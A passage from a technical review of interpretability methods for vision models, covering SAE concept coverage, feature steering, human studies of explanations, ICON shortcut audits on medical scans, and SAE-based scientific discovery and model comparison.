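SAEs combine their vectors using only positive or zero coefficients, so the possible sums fill a cone. With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. Coverage is the share of the squared length of the bottleneck's directions that the cone reproduces. It is 1 for (1, 2), which lies in the cone, and 0.5 for (−1, 1), whose nearest point in the cone is (0, 1). The calculation also favours sums that use few vectors.

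Rocchi and colleagues compared trained TopK SAEs with random ones on three vision models and two datasets. The random SAE had higher coverage in all six comparisons, two of which are shown in the table. Predictability (R²) is the share of the variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that a linear formula can predict from the SAE's coefficients.

| Model and data | SAE | Coverage | Predictability |
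|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | trained | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, birds | random | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | trained | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | random | 0.91 | 0.20 |

Random vectors point in all directions, so their cone is wide and contains almost anything, while trained vectors are more concentrated. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage is meaningful only alongside the other measures, all of which favoured the trained SAEs. On ImageNet, the difference in predictability is large enough to be convincing. On birds, even a random SAE keeps most of the information about the concepts, so high predictability there is weak evidence.

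The coverage of 0.01 is also a problem for the original hypothesis that a good SAE's cone should contain the human concepts. The trained SAE holds much of the information about those concepts, but hardly any of their directions lie in its cone. The low coverage could be due to the bottleneck used as the reference, because its directions are the weights of a concept predictor, and suppressor variables can distort those weights. Rocchi and colleagues treat the bottleneck as only a partial reference, since its concepts depend on which labels people chose.

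### Changing a feature and redrawing the image

The tests with edited pictures measure how features respond to changes in the image. Researchers can also do the reverse and change a feature to see what happens. Shah and colleagues did this for whole components when they checked COAR's predictions on new ablations, but a change in a logit does not reveal what visual property a feature represents. In *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026), Gu, Beattie and colleagues used a decoder that turns a vision model's patch activations back into a picture, so that a person can see the effect of changing a feature.

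They multiply a feature's coefficient u by a factor γ and leave the rest of the activation h alone:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) × u × v

Here v is the feature's concept vector. If u is 2 and γ is 4, the formula adds 6v to the activation. Because it adds only the change, the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the picture. The altered activations, limited to the patches where the feature is most active, then pass through the model's last layer and the decoder.

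One feature was active on birds with pale tail feathers. The researchers could not tell from its top images whether it represented the colour, the position of the tail or birds in flight. When they increased the feature's activation, the tail in the redrawn picture turned a brighter white, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

A test of whether such pictures improve explanations used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and vision model, with five pairs of similar photographs per feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was given an explanation and predicted which photograph in each pair activated the feature more. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows results for DINOv3.

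| Explanation | North American birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same plus redrawn pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The redrawn pictures helped in seven of the eight combinations tested, but by 1.8 points at most. Adding ordinary photographs with low activation helped more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Such photographs are also much easier to obtain, so the redrawn pictures are best kept for features that ordinary photographs leave ambiguous.

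Gu and colleagues also tested how far to trust the pictures by feeding each redrawn picture back into the vision model and checking whether the feature had changed as intended. Features of single patches moved in the right direction only 64.4% of the time. In the other cases, a reader could wrongly conclude that the visual change raises the feature. The error may come from the SAE, the decoder or the model's remaining layer.

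Control was better for features of the class token, which the decoder cannot draw directly. The researchers used gradients to find the patch features that most affect a class-token feature, then shifted the patches along a combination of those features' vectors. The class-token feature moved in the right direction 87.0% of the time. In one case, the most influential patch feature resembled DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concept, which is active around an object but not on it.

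## Testing whether people understand the parts

Gu and colleagues had a language model judge their explanations, but most explanations are meant for people. Researchers have therefore asked people to predict a model's output, to pick the image that activates a unit, or to point to a feature in a new picture and describe it. Someone who can do one of these tasks may fail at another. For example, a person may easily see that a set of crops all show stripes but be unable to predict which photographs the network will call zebras.

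### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, consider a classifier understood if a person can predict its answers to new pictures, including its mistakes. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** InceptionV1 had learned from biased photographs to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
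- **Leaves:** A network sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused the two species.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. The new pictures had no explanations because a heatmap could reveal an answer without helping anyone understand it. One group never saw explanations, and a control group saw maps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong about half the pictures, so knowing the animals didn't help participants predict its answers.

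The benchmark's score compares the accuracy of people who studied explanations with that of people who did not:

utility = average accuracy with explanations / average accuracy without them

In the husky task, people without explanations averaged 61.6% over the three rounds, and people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 82.5%. Grad-CAM's utility is therefore 82.5/61.6 = 1.34.

Fel and colleagues later tested CRAFT and ACE on the same tasks.

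| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated maps (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT was clearly the most useful method in the husky task, where its users predicted 94% of the answers. Its concepts alone were about as useful as Grad-CAM, and the rest of its lead came from adding a heatmap for each concept. In the leaf task, it nearly tied with the best heatmaps, with 86% accuracy against 85% for SmoothGrad.

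On foxes, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations predicted 52% of the answers, barely better than guessing, while people without explanations predicted 60%. The scores for heatmaps and for people without explanations are identical in the two papers, so CRAFT's users were probably a separate, later group. Differences between the groups could matter for scores near 1 but are unlikely to explain the large gain in the husky task.

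### Why heatmaps did not help with foxes

Colin and colleagues found that neither low faithfulness nor complexity explained why the heatmaps had failed on foxes. On the other two tasks, the methods with the best deletion scores, a measure of faithfulness, were, if anything, less useful. Complexity, which the researchers measured by how well a heatmap compresses as a JPEG file, did matter in the husky task.

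The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. For example, both species have ears, so a heatmap that marks the ears does not help people predict the classifier's answer. Colin and colleagues concluded that people need "what" information as well as "where".

CRAFT's result complicates this conclusion, because CRAFT supplies "what" information and still did not help. Its concepts may have been too coarse to separate two kinds of fox. Or the fox classifier's mistakes may not follow a simple rule, whereas a rule about the background covers much of what the husky classifier does. Fifteen examples might be enough to learn the background rule but not a more complicated one. The benchmark has only one failed task, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

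### Finding the intruder

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the crops that represent a concept look as if they belong together. They showed people five crops from the same class, one of which came from a different concept, and asked them to find the intruder. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The researchers then repeated the test with CRAFT's sub-concepts.

| Participants | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p-value |
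|---|---|---|---|
| 36 machine-learning experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| 37 laypeople | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

Both groups found most of the intruders, so the original concepts were already fairly coherent. The evidence that splitting them helps is weak. If splitting made no difference, a gap as large as the experts' would appear about 18% of the time, and the laypeople's result only just passes the usual 5% threshold. In CRAFT's matching test, mentioned earlier, both groups showed a clearer preference for sub-concepts, choosing them about 75% of the time.

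### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Most experiments on single units use a forced choice between two pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task to test feature visualisation on InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. They then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly activate the unit.

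People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images as examples, 92% with ordinary photographs, and close to 50% without examples. The researchers had intended the photographs as a simple baseline. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that researchers had hand-picked as interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

A person can recognise the photographs that most activate a unit without knowing which part of them matters. To test whether people know which part matters, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed them two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and asked which copy activated the unit more. People were right 60% of the time without examples and only about 67% of the time with them, whether the examples were synthetic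 or real. Even without examples, a person might do better than chance by assuming that the main object matters.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) then used the original task to compare nine models, collecting over 130,000 responses on 767 units. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With real photographs as examples, people scored around 80% for every model, and none of the newer models beat InceptionV1.

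Even the scores of 80% exaggerate how well people understood the units, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of a unit's activation. In a harder version, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance, even though the photograph with the higher activation still activated the unit more than about 99% of ImageNet images do. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images but could predict little about its ordinary behaviour.

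*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) replaced the participants with a model of image similarity. Its scores for individual units correlated with people's at 0.80. This let the researchers score more than 70 million units from 835 models, and they found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of −0.54). A first test of SAEs on vision models found no systematic improvement over the original units.

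### Answering by elimination

Participants can sometimes make the correct forced choice without knowing what a unit detects. If the images that activate the unit least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, they can choose the other one. Three people in the study by Borowski and colleagues said the least activating images played an important role in their decisions.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tried to close the loophole by matching what the images showed. If the images that activated a unit most strongly showed birds, they looked for birds among the images that activated it least. They compared neurons with dictionary vectors in three experiments with 481 people. For each neuron, they used CRAFT to factorise the layer's activations for the neuron's 300 strongest images into ten concepts, then tested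 the concept that was most often the strongest.

| Network | Subjects matched? | Neurons | Dictionary vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary vectors than with neurons in all three experiments. With matched subjects, accuracy rose in deeper layers for the vectors but showed no significant trend for neurons. ResNet-50 was significantly easier to interpret than VGG16 with dictionary vectors but not with neurons.

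These results favour dictionaries over neurons, but they do not show that neurons are meaningless, since people still chose correctly for them about three times out of four. The dictionaries were also unusually small, because each covered only the images that activate one neuron. Colin and colleagues add that matching subjects only partly closed the loophole.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much elimination helps. They repeated the 2023 task with two of its models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000. These images contain almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

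The 2023 study scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Measured from the new baselines, the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 gaining 26 points and ResNet-50 gaining 23. The reversal is uncertain because each baseline has a margin of error of about two points, and the original scores have their own. But the difference between the baselines is unlikely to be due to chance, so raw scores from this task are not a fair way to compare models.

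### Pointing to features and describing them

In the main study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants did not choose between two pictures. Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The others were DINOv2, DINOv3, and two models trained on images and text, CLIP and SigLIP. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

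The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of each model (the second-to-last for the two supervised models) and added a linear classifier for ImageNet. They chose 559 photographs from different categories and selected the three SAE features that mattered most to each model's prediction for each photograph. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a synthetic image for each feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active.

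In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Let p be the share of the photograph's heatmap pixels with values no higher than the clicked pixel's, and m the share with values no higher than the heatmap's average. The localizability score is

0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If m is 0.8, a click with p = 0.9 scores 0.75, and a click with p = 0.4 scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. However, random clicks would average 0.35 in this example, and closer to 0.5 as m approaches 0.5. Guessing therefore scores lower on features with small, concentrated areas of activity.

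In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the most active areas of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Localizability (× 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
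|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than the four newer models of about the same size on all three measures of interpretability. But the smaller ViT-S was less than a point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability, so the supervised models' advantage depends largely on ViT-B. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability and agreement. Confidence was also a poor guide in Kim and colleagues' test of heatmaps.

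Using CLIP to judge descriptions could have favoured some models, so the researchers rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models, including SigLIP itself. SigLIP's features still came last.

### What predicted the scores

Colin and colleagues compared the three scores with other properties of the models. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
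|---|---|---|---|
| Features active in small areas | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Similarity judgements like people's, broad categories | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Similarity judgements like people's, fine detail | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at grouping parts of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

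Only the results in the first two rows are statistically significant. A second dataset on broad categories gave weaker correlations of 0.6 to 0.71, which were not significant.

Small areas of activity are plausibly easier for people to interpret, because a feature active on a beak gives them something definite to point to and name. The link with localizability could partly reflect errors in the heatmaps, since the researchers used heatmaps for both measurements. The agreement score is better evidence because it compares only people's words. However, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relation among individual units in 2023 and found no reliable one. The pattern across six models may therefore come from something else that varies between them.

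DINOv3 scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, and its training includes a stage that keeps the activations of individual patches distinct. Colin and colleagues suggest that training of this kind could make models more interpretable. The two models also differ in training data, so a fair test would train the same model with and without that stage.

The researchers conclude that interpretability is largely independent of how well a model performs. Six models are too few to establish this, because with so few a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.8 to count as significant. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy at classifying and outlining objects are all negative, some are fairly strong, and they are in line with the −0.54 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models. More accurate models may well have features that are somewhat harder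 to interpret.

### Heatmaps and SAEs as the standard

A click counts as correct only if it agrees with a heatmap, which may be wrong. The study made its heatmaps with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the feature responds. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with another method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first and SigLIP and DINOv2 still took the last two places. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below CLIP and DINOv3. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71, which is not statistically significant with six models. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are therefore more reliable than the order of the other four.

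Pointing is also a poor test for some features. For example, a person could understand DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concept and still not know where around the object to click.

The features also depend on the SAEs. When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model, only about half the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in it, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Counting only the matched features changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points, so instability does not explain the main differences. But both SAEs would split a concept that has several dimensions, as many of DINOv3's seem to. People might then fail to name a fragment of a concept they would recognise as a whole, and the model would score low because of how the SAE had divided the concept.

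## What the decompositions have revealed in practice

A decomposition that seems informative may have recovered only what researchers already knew, suggested something new that a separate experiment then confirmed, or produced a group of images that someone gave a plausible name. Only a confirmed result adds reliable knowledge about a model, and a simpler method might have found even that.

### Testing correlated concepts together

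Finding shortcuts is one of the main practical uses. COAR's edits reduced shortcuts that researchers already knew about, and TCAV linked a network's errors on mild diabetic retinopathy to one type of aneurysm. Someone auditing a medical model usually suspects more shortcuts than this, such as age, sex, income and scanner settings, many of which correlate with one another.

Suppose ten men and ten women have brain scans, and a neuron outputs 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. Eight of the men and two of the women have high incomes. The neuron's output doesn't depend on income, but it still predicts income correctly for 16 of the 20 people. Tested alone, income explains 36% of the variance in the output. A regression that includes both concepts correctly attributes all the variance to sex.

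*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) extends this joint regression to whole layers. Its list of concepts includes the outcome the model predicts.

1. Find a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the neurons that have the largest possible covariance across the images.
2. Subtract what these sums account for and repeat, until a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
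3. For each pair, add the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the largest weight, and credit each concept only with the extra variance it explains.

In every layer, the credits and the unexplained share sum to 1, so researchers can follow a concept from the early layers to the output.

Sex has the larger weight in the example, so it enters first and gets all the credit. The rule is less fair when a network uses both concepts. If a neuron simply added two equally variable concepts with a correlation of 0.6, the one that entered first would get 80% of the credit and the other 20%, and chance differences in the data would decide the order. Rane and colleagues chose the rule to reduce false alarms, but it can give a low score to a concept the network uses if that concept correlates with a high-scoring one.

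One test of ICON used 90 small networks trained on artificial images with known causes. Of the 100 available concepts, 85 had no effect on the images. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. When the correlation between the irrelevant concepts and those that affected the images rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear classifiers assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned to them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. But the concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, so the test did not cover cases where two correlated concepts both matter.

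### Shortcuts in skin and brain images

For a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues added a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset and trained a network on each version. Across these networks, the lens's share of the importance that ICON assigned at the logits rose from about 0% to 43%. For the network trained without the lens, the share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even when the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the audit pictures was 0.94. A linear classifier's score for the lens reached 12%.

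This shortcut was planted, so ICON only recovered known structure. Comparing accuracy with and without the lens would also have exposed it, and the researchers used that comparison as their reference. Both methods require someone to suspect the lens, since ICON can only test concepts on its list.

For two brain-scan models, the correct explanation was not known in advance. One identified binge drinkers among middle-aged and older people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, and binge drinking itself explained essentially nothing more. Retraining the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated lowered its accuracy to 53.3%, which confirms that most of the apparent signal came from sex.

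A much simpler check, the correlation between sex and binge drinking, would have raised the same suspicion. It was 0.23 in the original data. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the network. Sex also ranked highly in linear classifiers, but binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction mattered as well. ICON went further by showing that little besides sex was needed to explain the network's output.

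The other model estimated people's age with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its estimates to actual age and less than 1% to the 30 other concepts. Linear classifiers ranked employment status, sex and income among the top concepts after age. To settle the disagreement, Rane and colleagues built test sets in which a concept no longer correlated with age. They could do this for six of the eight concepts in question, and the model's error did not change significantly for any of them. A more sensitive statistical test found that the estimates depended slightly on the three concepts ICON had ranked highest after age: the scan date, reaction time and how often people drank alcohol.

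About 22% of the variance remained unexplained. That remainder is essentially the brain-age gap, the difference between estimated and actual age that researchers hope will reveal accelerated ageing. ICON therefore makes several alternative explanations of the gap less likely, but it doesn't show that the gap reflects disease.

Both brain findings concern the model's final output, where ICON may not have been necessary. In the simulation, ordinary multiple regression was slightly more accurate than ICON at the output, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. ICON had a clear advantage in the hidden layers and with small samples. Its accuracy levelled off at about 250 annotated images, while the regression needed about 5,000 to match it in one of the hidden layers.

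### From everyday scenes to butterflies

Scientists may also want to find visual traits that nobody has listed. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) first checked whether SAEs recover traits that people have already labelled. They trained an SAE with 16,384 concepts on DINOv3's activations for ImageNet patches, without labels. Then, for each type of object or surface labelled in ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, they looked for the concept that best detected it.

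Average precision measures how well a concept ranks patches with the label above patches without it. A perfect score is 1. The last column counts the classes with a score of at least 0.3.

| Method | Variance not reproduced | Average precision | Classes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 62% | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 35% | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 36% | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| SAE | 21% | 0.224 | 26.4% |

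The SAE clearly beat the simpler methods, although it had no good match for almost three quarters of the classes. It also used more concepts per patch, an average of 379 compared with 256 for PCA and semi-NMF. The extra concepts do not explain its lead, because a nested SAE that used only 6.5 concepts per patch reached an average precision of 0.319, even though it left 70% of the variance unexplained, more than any method in the table.

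On photographs of fish, a nested SAE found good matches for nine of ten labelled body parts. Parts that covered fewer patches were harder to recover. This is a drawback for discovery, since a trait biologists have overlooked may well be small or rare.

The researchers then compared subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that mimic each other. They took each concept's highest value in every photograph and computed

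selectivity = 2 × |A − 0.5|

where A is the AUROC for telling the two subspecies apart by that value. If A is 0.9, the selectivity is 0.8. The highest-ranked concepts included real traits that experts use to tell the subspecies apart. The method needed only the subspecies labels, not a list of traits. Beattie and colleagues present these results as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown phenomena to future work. They also compared SAEs with PCA and k-means on everyday scenes, not on the butterflies, where a simpler method might have worked too.

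*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) applied PCA and SAEs to a network trained to classify galaxies, using images from the Euclid space telescope. PCA mainly found features that match the questions volunteers answer in the Galaxy Zoo project. SAEs matched those labels better and also found interpretable features that the questions do not cover, many of which PCA would apparently have missed. These features are still only candidate discoveries, because a recognisable pattern outside an existing scheme need not correspond to a distinct physical process.

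### When the name comes from the top images

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) used top images to name the SAE concepts of a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The concepts appeared to include cockpits, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

One concept mostly marked rear landing gear, but it sometimes marked the area around the engine, and all its top images showed Boeing 737s. It could stand for landing gear, a combination of parts or anything typical of a 737. Sharma then blurred the marked regions and ablated concepts inside the network, but neither test can show which interpretation is correct. Testing the concept on photographs of other aircraft with similar landing gear would help more.

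### CT and MRI slices

Medical images have a rich set of labels, but there is less evidence from clinicians. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans to decompose the activations of BiomedParse, a model built for biomedical images, and the general-purpose model DINOv3.

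The SAEs reproduced 89% to 94% of the variance in BiomedParse's activations and 65% to 84% in DINOv3's, depending on the settings. But they also reproduced 59% to 92% for a version of BiomedParse with random weights, whose activations were far less useful for recognising anatomy. The random version's AUROC was at most 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for each trained model's original activations. High reconstruction quality is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are medically useful.

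Ten SAE concepts recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUROC and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate the result, because random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would recover 55%. BiomedParse's AUROC fell from 0.907 to about 0.80. The ten concepts kept about 73% of BiomedParse's performance above chance and about 61% of DINOv3's.

A vision-language model described the 100 most coherent concepts from each of two models, DINOv3 and BiomedParse. A separate run of the same vision-language model then tried to pick the right description for each concept out of five. It picked correctly for 83 of DINOv3's concepts and 70 of BiomedParse's, while guessing would get 20 right per model on average. The four wrong descriptions came from other concepts chosen at random, so some were probably easy to rule out.

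No clinician checked the concepts, and Wesp and colleagues name expert evaluation as a key next step. The dataset also excludes diseased anatomy. The study shows that SAEs can recover organs, scan types and viewing planes, but the scans' existing labels already include most of this information. The researchers compared SAEs with the original activations and the random network, but not with PCA or k-means, so the study doesn't show that an SAE is needed to recover this information.

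### What changes when CLIP learns a task

A method called MaPLe adapts CLIP to a new task without changing its weights, by adding a few learned lists of numbers to the inputs of its image and text networks. This often raises accuracy sharply, either because CLIP detects new visual properties or because it connects properties it already detected to the right classes.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared these explanations on eleven tasks. They trained an SAE with 49,152 concepts on the original CLIP and applied it to CLIP before and after adaptation. For each class, they counted how many of the most frequently active concepts stayed the same. The table gives averages for the classes used in training.

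| Task | Accuracy | Active before and after | Newly active | No longer active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56.3% → 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 53.1% → 75.2% | 8.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Satellite images | 42.6% → 73.1% | 6.9 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

Adaptation raised accuracy on flowers by 32 points with almost no change in the active concepts. Results were similar for most other tasks, with satellite images the main exception. When Lim and colleagues kept only the top concepts for each class, the adapted model was also more accurate than the original model with the same number of concepts. They conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to new classes. Accuracy fell by about a point on flower classes left out of the training, which is consistent with the connections being specific to the trained classes.

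This is a new finding about CLIP, and the ablations support it. But the dictionary came from the original model, so it may have no vector for a property that only the adapted model detects. The counts also don't reflect changes in how strongly a concept is active, as long as it stays above a threshold. A simpler experiment, without an SAE, could test part of the conclusion by combining the adapted text network with the original image network. This would show how much of the improvement requires no change in the image activations.

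### How two models differ

Two models with similar accuracy may rely on different concepts. To find such differences, *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) extracts concepts from each model with CRAFT, then uses linear regression to predict one model's concept coefficients from the other model's activations. If the predictions correlate poorly with the actual coefficients, the other model probably lacks the concept, or at least does not store it in linear form.

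One test of the method used bird photographs with a pink square added. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the common eiders, so it was a useful clue to the species. In the second network's, it appeared on half the pictures of every species. The method recovered this known difference. It found a concept for the square in the first network that the second network's activations could not predict, with a similarity of about zero.

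On ordinary photographs, a ResNet-50 had a "barbell" concept that seemed to show hands lifting weights. Predictions from a small vision transformer were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures with hands and people. From looking at the images, the researchers suggest that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights. ChatGPT-4o described the difference in much the same way, but it saw the same kind of image collages, so its description doesn't independently confirm theirs. Editing the hands out of the photographs would be an independent test.

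Later that year, *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) showed that dictionaries can miss differences between similar models. It compared an early and a late version of a small network that recognises the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, with accuracies of 94% and 98%. NMF's top images looked practically the same for both versions. The versions differed on ambiguous digits, whose small coefficients kept them out of the top images. SAEs and k-means did not reveal this difference either.

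Their alternative, RDX, compares distances between images instead of using concept vectors. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance in each model, then looks for groups that are close together in one model but not in the other. It divides each difference in rank by the smaller rank, so that close neighbours count most. A pair ranked 1 in one model and 101 in the other gets a score of 100, while a pair ranked 500 and 600 gets 0.2. For the digits, RDX found groups of oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that the early version confused. When the researchers deleted "spotted wing" from a bird model's list of concepts, RDX showed that the altered model mixed spotted and plain wings. A version of NMF gave nearly identical explanations for the original and altered models.

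In these tests, comparing distances directly worked better than building a dictionary for each model. Kondapaneni and colleagues also used RDX on models whose differences they did not know in advance. The results suggested that DINOv2 separates tan gibbons from gibbons with white chin fur, while the original DINO mixes them. The distances show that the models group these photographs differently, but the descriptions of the groups again come from people looking at the pictures. Such differences also do not always affect performance. For four kinds of maple tree, only some of the differences RDX found between two versions of CLIP matched differences in how they classified the trees.
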